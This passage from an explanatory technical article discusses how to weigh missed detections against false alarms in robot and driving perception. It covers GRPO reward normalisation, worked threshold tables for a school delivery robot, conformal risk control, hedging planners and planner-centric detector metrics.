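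He and colleagues found the two-reward problem in practice. Groups with all three outcomes (right, wrong and "I don't know") were rare and became rarer as training went on. Eventually, most groups contained only one reward value, which teaches the model nothing, and most of the rest contained two. When the researchers repeated the earlier method, the curves for targets of 10, 50 and 90 percent were almost identical.

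According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the division also makes GRPO give extra weight to the easiest and hardest prompts. By its formula, an improvement on a prompt that the model gets right 1 percent of the time counts five times as much as one on a prompt it gets right half the time. A scene's influence on training then depends on its difficulty instead of on the harm an error there could do. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that the division pushed models towards overconfidence when they predicted uncertain outcomes. Without the division, the training signal was roughly unbiased.

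### Ways to keep the costs

The most direct remedy, which He and colleagues used, is to subtract the group mean and skip the division. Without the division, however, a few prompts with strict targets can dominate training and make it unstable, because the penalty t/(1 − t) is 9 for a target of 90 percent and 999 for 99.9 percent. They therefore multiplied all the rewards for a given target by (1 − t)^s, and raised s from 0 to 1 during training. This scales the rewards for right and wrong answers by the same factor, so the threshold doesn't change.

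The model then responded to its targets. As the target rose from 10 to 90 percent, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68 to 81 percent. This succeeded where earlier attempts had failed, but 81 percent accuracy still falls short of the 90 percent target. The training used no target above 90 percent, so it doesn't show whether a model could learn the 99.9 percent that a report about a stove might need.

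Skipping GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cause trouble when a reward has several parts. In *GDPO* (2026), small models learned to use software tools, with separate rewards for correct calls and correct format. A model trained with ordinary GRPO used the right format 76 percent of the time, while one trained without the division never did. Standardising each reward separately before adding them gave 81 percent. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), by contrast, dropping the division improved results when rewards were noisy and finely graded, and made little difference when they were sparse and clean. Teams probably have to test it on their own reward.

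Separate rewards for misses and false detections could preserve the relative weights of the two errors if the program standardised each reward and then multiplied it by its weight. In an image with a person, only the reward for misses would vary between answers, and its weight would still take effect. Standardising the total again within the group would cancel that weight. Yu and colleagues standardised the total within the group for the parallel version of GroundAnything, but across the whole batch of prompts for the autoregressive version, which would preserve the weights. Neither version has separate rewards for the two errors, so this method remains a suggestion.

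Designers can also keep the division and change how often each kind of image appears in training. If the warehouse team shows images with people 1,000 times as often as they naturally occur, people appear in about half of the training images. A 50 percent threshold on those images corresponds to the 0.1 percent threshold the team wanted in the warehouse. Multiplying A by a weight for each scene, after the division, has a similar effect without repeating images. Both methods require knowing which training images contain a hazard, but grounding datasets already have those labels. A team can also adjust the threshold after training if the model produces a usable score.

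### Few examples in robotics and driving

As of 2026, published rewards that give a robot or vehicle different penalties for missing an object and hallucinating one appear to be rare. Of the designs above, only VD-DeepStack sets a separate penalty for each error, and it inspects factory parts. Its penalties are 0.2 and 0.1, but the paper doesn't estimate what a missed or false defect costs the factory.

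One reason may be that designers have learned to distrust complicated rewards. Tripathy and Krishnan first tried a reward with six components and 15 adjustable settings, which made training unstable. They replaced it with the IoU of the final box plus a small reward for valid format. But a reward needs only two numbers to penalize misses and false detections differently.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) is a related example from driving. In a recording from a full-sized vehicle, its reward was positive while the road was clear and turned sharply negative when an obstacle entered the critical area ahead, which encourages the driving software to steer around it. This reward penalizes the vehicle for being in danger, whereas a grounding reward would penalize it for failing to detect the danger. The reward also depends partly on a vision-language model's description of the road. If that model misses an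 obstacle, the software can approach the obstacle without penalty, and if the model hallucinates one, the software learns to swerve on a clear road.

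## Putting the cost ratio in the reward, the threshold or the planner

Engineers can build a cost ratio into the reward that trains a robot's detector, the threshold on the detector's output, or the planner that chooses the robot's movements. We can compare these options using a robot that delivers parcels around a school at 1 or 2 metres per second. Its route runs along a corridor that is nearly always empty and past the entrance where children arrive.

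Suppose somebody is in the robot's way in one case out of 10,000 in the corridor and one out of 20 at the entrance. Its sensors give a d' of 3 in both places. A pointless stop costs 1, and hitting somebody in the corridor at 1 metre per second costs 250. Doubling the speed quadruples the impact energy, so assume that it quadruples the cost too. Assume that hitting a small child at the entrance is four times as bad as hitting an adult in the corridor. The cost rule then gives these thresholds.

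| Place and speed | Cost of a miss | Stop above this probability | Threshold c on the evidence | People missed | Empty cases with a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 1 m/s | 250 | 0.40% | 2.73 | 39% | 0.3% |
| Corridor, 2 m/s | 1,000 | 0.10% | 2.27 | 23% | 1.2% |
| Entrance, 1 m/s | 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.18 | 0.2% | 43% |
| Entrance, 2 m/s | 4,000 | 0.025% | −0.28 | 0.05% | 61% |

In each place, the higher speed cuts the probability threshold to about a quarter of its value at the lower speed. The two middle rows have the same probability threshold, but the robot needs much weaker evidence to reach it at the entrance, where people are 500 times as common.

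At 2 metres per second, the robot would stop in 61 percent of the empty cases at the entrance, so it would hardly get past. The average cost per case there is 0.68 at the higher speed and 0.53 at the lower. Driving slowly past the entrance is worthwhile if the lost time counts for less than about 0.16 of a pointless stop per case.

### Costs in the training reward

A reward that penalizes a miss 1,000 times as heavily as a false detection trains the model to report a person even when the probability that one is present is only about 0.1 percent, as long as the training method doesn't cancel out the difference in penalties. The finished detector needs no further settings.

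Heavy penalties for dangerous misses during training can also push a network to use more of its limited capacity on telling people from shadows, and less on distant parked cars. That could raise d' for the objects that matter most, which changing a threshold cannot do. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) cites one training loss of this kind, which gives more weight to the side of each object nearest the car and raised average precision.

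Taylor and colleagues found no such benefit. They trained separate models for different weightings of the two errors, and the total cost was within 0.3 percent of what they got by moving the threshold of a single model. But their models only rescored the output of a finished detector, so they couldn't recover evidence the detector had discarded. It is still unclear whether training the detector itself with these costs would improve it.

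The drawback is that the reward fixes one ratio. A model trained at a ratio of 1,000 suits the two middle rows of the table. In the other two, its average cost is 30 to 34 percent above the minimum, even if it estimates probabilities correctly in both the corridor and the entrance. If it has instead learned a fixed evidence threshold from the corridor, it would miss 23 of every 100 people at the entrance, and its average cost there at 2 metres per second would be 46 instead of 0.68.

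### A threshold set after training

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, made the case for keeping costs out of training. Elkan first showed how to put them in by changing the mix of examples. If a learning method normally answers yes above 50 percent and the designers want a threshold of p*, they multiply the number of object-free examples by

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}.$$

For a threshold of 0.1 percent, they keep one empty image in 999. But Elkan argued that changing the balance of the training data has little effect on standard Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, and recommended training on the data as they are, then applying the costs to the model's probabilities. His argument doesn't automatically apply to today's neural networks, but applying the costs after training is still more practical, because when the school changes the robot's speed limit, the operator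 can change one number without retraining the model.

Elkan also derived how to correct a probability when the base rate changes from b to b′. In terms of odds, the correction is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

Moving from the corridor to the entrance multiplies the odds by 526. A dark shape that has a 0.1 percent chance of being a person in the corridor has about a 35 percent chance at the entrance. The formula assumes that people look the same to the sensors in both places, and that empty scenes do too. Children are smaller than the adults in the corridor, so the correction would be only approximate here.

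Elkan's paper also includes a warning about how costs are counted. A published set of costs for bank loans charged 1 for refusing a good customer and nothing for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The robot's costs contain a similar mistake, because they count the delay from a stop only when nobody is there, although the parcel is delayed either way. Correcting this hardly changes the threshold at a cost ratio of 1,000, but raises it from a third to a half at a ratio of 2.

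All of this depends on calibration, which failed in fog when Taylor and colleagues tested it. Calibration is also hard to check at very low thresholds. If a detector gives 10,000 shapes a probability of 0.1 percent each, about ten of them should be people, but chance could easily make it seven or thirteen. A team would need a very large set of labelled images to find out whether the robot's probabilities are right near the threshold.

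### Conformal risk control

A team that doesn't trust the probabilities can set the threshold directly from labelled images kept out of training. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes how to do this so that the expected miss rate stays below a chosen limit α.

For the robot, the team collects n images with people in them. At each possible threshold c, it works out the share of people that the detector misses in each image, written m₁(c) to mₙ(c). It then picks the strictest threshold that satisfies

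$$\frac{m_1(c) + \dots + m_n(c) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The added 1 represents the next image the robot will meet, on the worst-case assumption that the detector misses everyone in it. With a limit of 5 percent, the average miss rate can be at most 4.0 percent in a sample of 99 images and 4.9 percent in a sample of 999. A limit of 0.1 percent requires at least 999 images without a single miss.

The sample should contain only images with people, because a robot that never stops would easily pass a test that included images of the empty corridor.

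The method worked as intended when the sample matched the test data. Angelopoulos and colleagues limited the missed area of polyps in gut images to 10 percent. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Many splits must therefore have slightly exceeded 10 percent, which the guarantee allows because it covers only the average.

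*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to object detectors, which also have to get an object's position and type right. When Taylor and colleagues repeated this on everyday photographs, the overall error was between 8.3 and 10.0 percent, against a limit of 10 percent.

The guarantee assumes that the new image is exchangeable with the sample, as if they had been shuffled together. Weather breaks this assumption, because a robot that meets fog will probably stay in it for hours. Taylor and colleagues tested thresholds on 200 splits of real traffic images, with a limit of 20 percent on missed objects. A single threshold calibrated on all weather together missed 25 percent of objects in fog and exceeded the limit in 98 percent of the splits. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept misses at about 19 percent,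 but they require the system to identify the weather, and the researchers' camera-based estimators could not reliably detect fog.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove a bound for data that have changed, but it loosens quickly because it adds up the differences between the new image's distribution and that of each sample image, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 sample images, a difference of 0.001 for each is enough to make the bound useless.

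Even when nothing has changed, an average miss rate of 5 percent could mean missing 20 percent of children and no adults, if children make up a quarter of the sample. The method also cannot recover people the detector gives no score, and it does not limit false alarms.

A team can't simply add false alarms to the loss, because the proof for conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious, and the combined loss from both errors falls and then rises. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) provides guarantees for such losses, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies the control to the system's choice of actions instead of to a detection threshold.

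### A planner that can slow down

A threshold offers the robot two choices, but a planner that receives the probability itself can also slow down. Suppose slowing down costs a tenth of a pointless stop if nobody is there. If somebody is there, it prevents 90 percent of the harm, because the robot hits less hard and has more time to notice the person. The expected costs are

$$\text{drive on: } pR, \qquad \text{slow down: } 0.1(1-p) + 0.1\,pR, \qquad \text{stop: } 1-p.$$

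Comparing them shows that the robot should slow down when the odds of a person exceed 1/(9R) and stop when they exceed 9/R. For a robot moving at 2 metres per second at the entrance, these thresholds correspond to probabilities of about 0.003 percent and 0.22 percent.

| Place and speed | Cost per case, stop or drive on | Cost per case with slowing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 1 m/s | 0.013 | 0.008 | 40% |
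| Corridor, 2 m/s | 0.035 | 0.019 | 46% |
| Entrance, 1 m/s | 0.53 | 0.32 | 39% |
| Entrance, 2 m/s | 0.68 | 0.47 | 31% |

The sensors are the same as before. In the corridor at 2 metres per second, the share of people the robot approaches at full speed falls from 23 to 7 percent. At the entrance, full stops in empty cases fall from 61 to 33 percent.

Slowing down helps when its cost, as a fraction of the cost of stopping, and the fraction of the harm it fails to prevent add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 0.2. If slowing cost half as much as stopping and prevented only half the harm, it would gain nothing. Asking a remote supervisor is another middle action, but it takes longer and works only if the supervisor answers.

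Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026), in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, tested a planner of this kind on simulated cars. It plans one shared movement for the next second, then a separate branch for each possibility, such as a pedestrian crossing or staying on the pavement. The shared movement must leave the car able to stop if the pedestrian crosses, so the car brakes gently until it is clear whether the pedestrian will cross. Uber's software, by contrast, held back hard braking while it checked.

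The researchers compared it with a planner that treats every possible obstacle as real and with an ideal planner that is given the truth in advance. Costs in the table combine harsh movements with departures from the desired speed or path, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Situation | Planner with branches | Treats all as real | Knows the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pedestrians per km, 5% cross | 30.8 | 65.9 | 15.5 |
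| 80 pedestrians per km, 25% cross | 115.7 | 127.6 | 115.2 |
| Obstacles, 90% of them false | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

The gain is largest when most possible hazards turn out to be harmless. When somebody is likely to cross, waiting to find out gains little. The car avoided all the real obstacles in the third test, but the simulated sensor produced only false detections and missed nothing. The test therefore did not cover missed objects, and a planner cannot hedge against a person if the detector assigns no probability to their being there.

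Planning for the obstacles took 37 milliseconds instead of 22, which is fast enough for a car that replans ten times a second. But the number of branches doubles with each uncertain obstacle, from four with two obstacles to 1,024 with ten, so a crowded school entrance would require shortcuts. A planner is also harder to audit than a threshold, which is a single number an inspector can read.

### Looking again

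A robot that slows down gains time for another look. If the errors in the two looks are independent, averaging them multiplies d' by the square root of 2, from 3 to 4.2. In the corridor at 2 metres per second, that would cut the average cost by 73 percent, before counting the time the second look takes. But a shadow that resembles a person will probably still resemble one a moment later. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, d' rises only to 3.08, and the second look barely helps. Moving to a different angle or using another sensor should help more than taking the same picture twice.

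In *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, Korchi and Waga (2026) had a simulated robot scan the squares ahead until it had enough evidence that they were free. Their rule keeps the chance of a collision during a whole mission below 5 percent, however often the robot checks its evidence. The rule divides the 5 percent among all the squares on the map, so on a 512 by 512 map the evidence for each square must favour "free" by about 5 million to 1.

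| Rule | Scans per mission | Missions with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| One scan at each position | 51 | 8.6% |
| Two scans | 108 | 1.2% |
| Four scans | 224 | 0 |
| Scan until the evidence is sufficient | 123 | 0 |

Over 324 missions, the flexible rule was as safe as taking four scans at each position and used 45 percent fewer scans. With other settings identical, it used 71 percent fewer when the sensor was good and 14 percent fewer when it was poor. These results assume independent errors. When Korchi and Waga gave the sensor a lasting bias in each square, the robot completed none of its 54 missions.

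The number of looks a robot needs also depends on its speed and how quickly it processes images. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) calculates this number for each movement, using a cautious detection rate of 75 percent instead of the measured 85 percent. If the looks were independent, bringing the chance of missing a hazard below 0.1 percent would take five looks at 75 percent and four at 85 percent.

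Looking again is a waste of time if the answer would not change what the robot does. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) therefore estimates how much a plan would improve if the system resolved a doubt. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the planner to decide where to look. The system first processes the whole image at low resolution. It then places imaginary objects around the car to find where one would change the planned braking. It uses higher resolution only for those places and for the detections that already affect the braking.

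In about 98 percent of frames from recorded drives, the system chose the same action as a full system that examined the whole image closely, while using about a quarter of the pixels. In simulated driving, it braked hard without need 3.07 times per run, compared with 3.97 for the full system. It also missed fewer occasions for braking, 0.28 per run against 0.33, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the recorded drives, however, part of the improvement in false braking came with more misses. Averaged over three datasets, precision rose from 55 to 64 percent while recall fell from 68 to 65 percent. The system also found only 24 to 45 percent of the relevant pedestrians and cyclists that the low-resolution pass had missed, which is a serious weakness for a robot at a school.

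### Scoring detectors by their effect on the plan

Most detector benchmarks count a missed car in a distant car park the same as one directly ahead. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring an error by how far it changes the plan. They trained a neural network on recorded drives to predict where a car would go over the next four seconds. For each moment t, let P_t be the predicted distribution of positions x given the true objects, and Q_t the distribution given the detected ones. The score, called planning KL-divergence, is

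$$\text{PKL} = \sum_t \sum_x P_t(x) \ln \frac{P_t(x)}{Q_t(x)}.$$

PKL is zero if the detector's errors leave the plan unchanged. Missing close or fast-moving vehicles raised the score most, as did detecting false objects on the car's likely path. The researchers then showed people 75 scenes in which PKL and a standard benchmark gave different rankings of which set of errors was more dangerous. Of the 730 answers, 79 percent matched PKL's ranking, though some comments suggested that people had misunderstood the task.

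PKL measures how much a detection error changes the plan, not how much harm the change does. Suppose a planner stops with 90 percent probability when a person is there and 10 percent when nobody is. Missing the person and detecting one who isn't there both score 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76, although only the miss can injure somebody. A team that selects detectors by PKL therefore still needs a cost ratio.

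The score also depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which develops a later metric of this kind, warns that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026), changing the amount of computing used for perception changed one planner's safety score in 45 situations, but in only 6 once the researchers removed false detections. A planner with different weaknesses might have been more sensitive to misses.

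Some newer metrics don't use a planner. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) counts only visible objects that matter for planning, and treats overestimating the distance to a vehicle as a dangerous error. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses simple geometric requirements for the detected boxes and checks its metric against collision rates in simulation.

Kaul and colleagues score the two errors separately, which makes the cost ratio visible. For a false object, they estimate how much speed the car would lose, and for a missed one, the hardest braking it would need to avoid a collision. Between 65 and 93 percent of errors fell below their thresholds for concern. They compared three detection systems, and the table gives results for two of them detecting cars in one dataset.

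| System | Critical false objects | Critical misses |
|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 4,816 | 696 |
| BEVFusion | 454 | 919 |

BEVFusion has 4,362 fewer critical false objects but 223 more critical misses, so it is the better choice only if a critical miss is less than about 20 times as bad as a critical false object. That figure is a rough guide, because about 90 percent of the critical misses lay outside the car's path and the researchers tested each system at only one threshold. A lower threshold might reduce BEVFusion's misses.

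### Disagreement about the costs

People have not agreed on how many late parcels are as bad as an injured child, and many would reject the comparison. The delivery company also pays for pointless stops while pedestrians suffer most of the harm from misses, so a company that chooses the ratio alone has an incentive to set it too low. In the first table, for example, the lowest-cost policy in the corridor at a ratio of 250 misses 39 percent of the people in the way, which few schools would accept even at walking pace.

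Every threshold implies a ratio, however, even if the team refuses to choose one. A rough figure is much better than none. Suppose the team sets the robot's ratio at 1,000 for the corridor at 2 metres per second. If the true ratio is 2,000, the average cost is 7 percent above the minimum. If the true ratio is ten times higher or lower than 1,000, the cost roughly doubles. People who disagree by a factor of two can therefore use almost the same threshold, and a team can publish results for a range of ratios. In Kaul and colleagues' comparison, people who put the ratio at 50 would choose the same system as people who put it at 5,000.

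Regulators can set limits on both errors, as the US braking rule does, so that carmakers know what passes without having to agree on how much weight to give an injury. Kaul and colleagues cite a limit of about 3.5 metres per second on the speed lost to false braking, from Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme. Choosing these limits still required someone to weigh the two errors.

Instead of weighting misses against false alarms, a team can cap the miss rate, as conformal risk control does, and then keep false alarms as low as the cap allows. A cap is easier to explain to parents than a cost ratio, but it can have perverse results. If the school requires the robot to detect 95 percent of people everywhere, and d' is 3, the threshold on the evidence is 1.36 in both the corridor and the entrance. That threshold implies that a miss is about 15,000 times as bad as a pointless stop in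 the corridor, but only 29 times as bad at the entrance, where people are much more common. The cap therefore gives far less weight to hitting a child at the entrance than to hitting an adult in the usually empty corridor.

Taylor and colleagues plan to combine the two approaches by using whichever is more cautious, the user's ratio or the ratio implied by a limit on misses. At 2 metres per second, the robot would use the ratio of 4,000 at the entrance and the 95 percent requirement in the corridor. In the corridor, it would stop needlessly in 8.8 percent of empty cases instead of 1.2 percent, and the school could decide whether that is too many.
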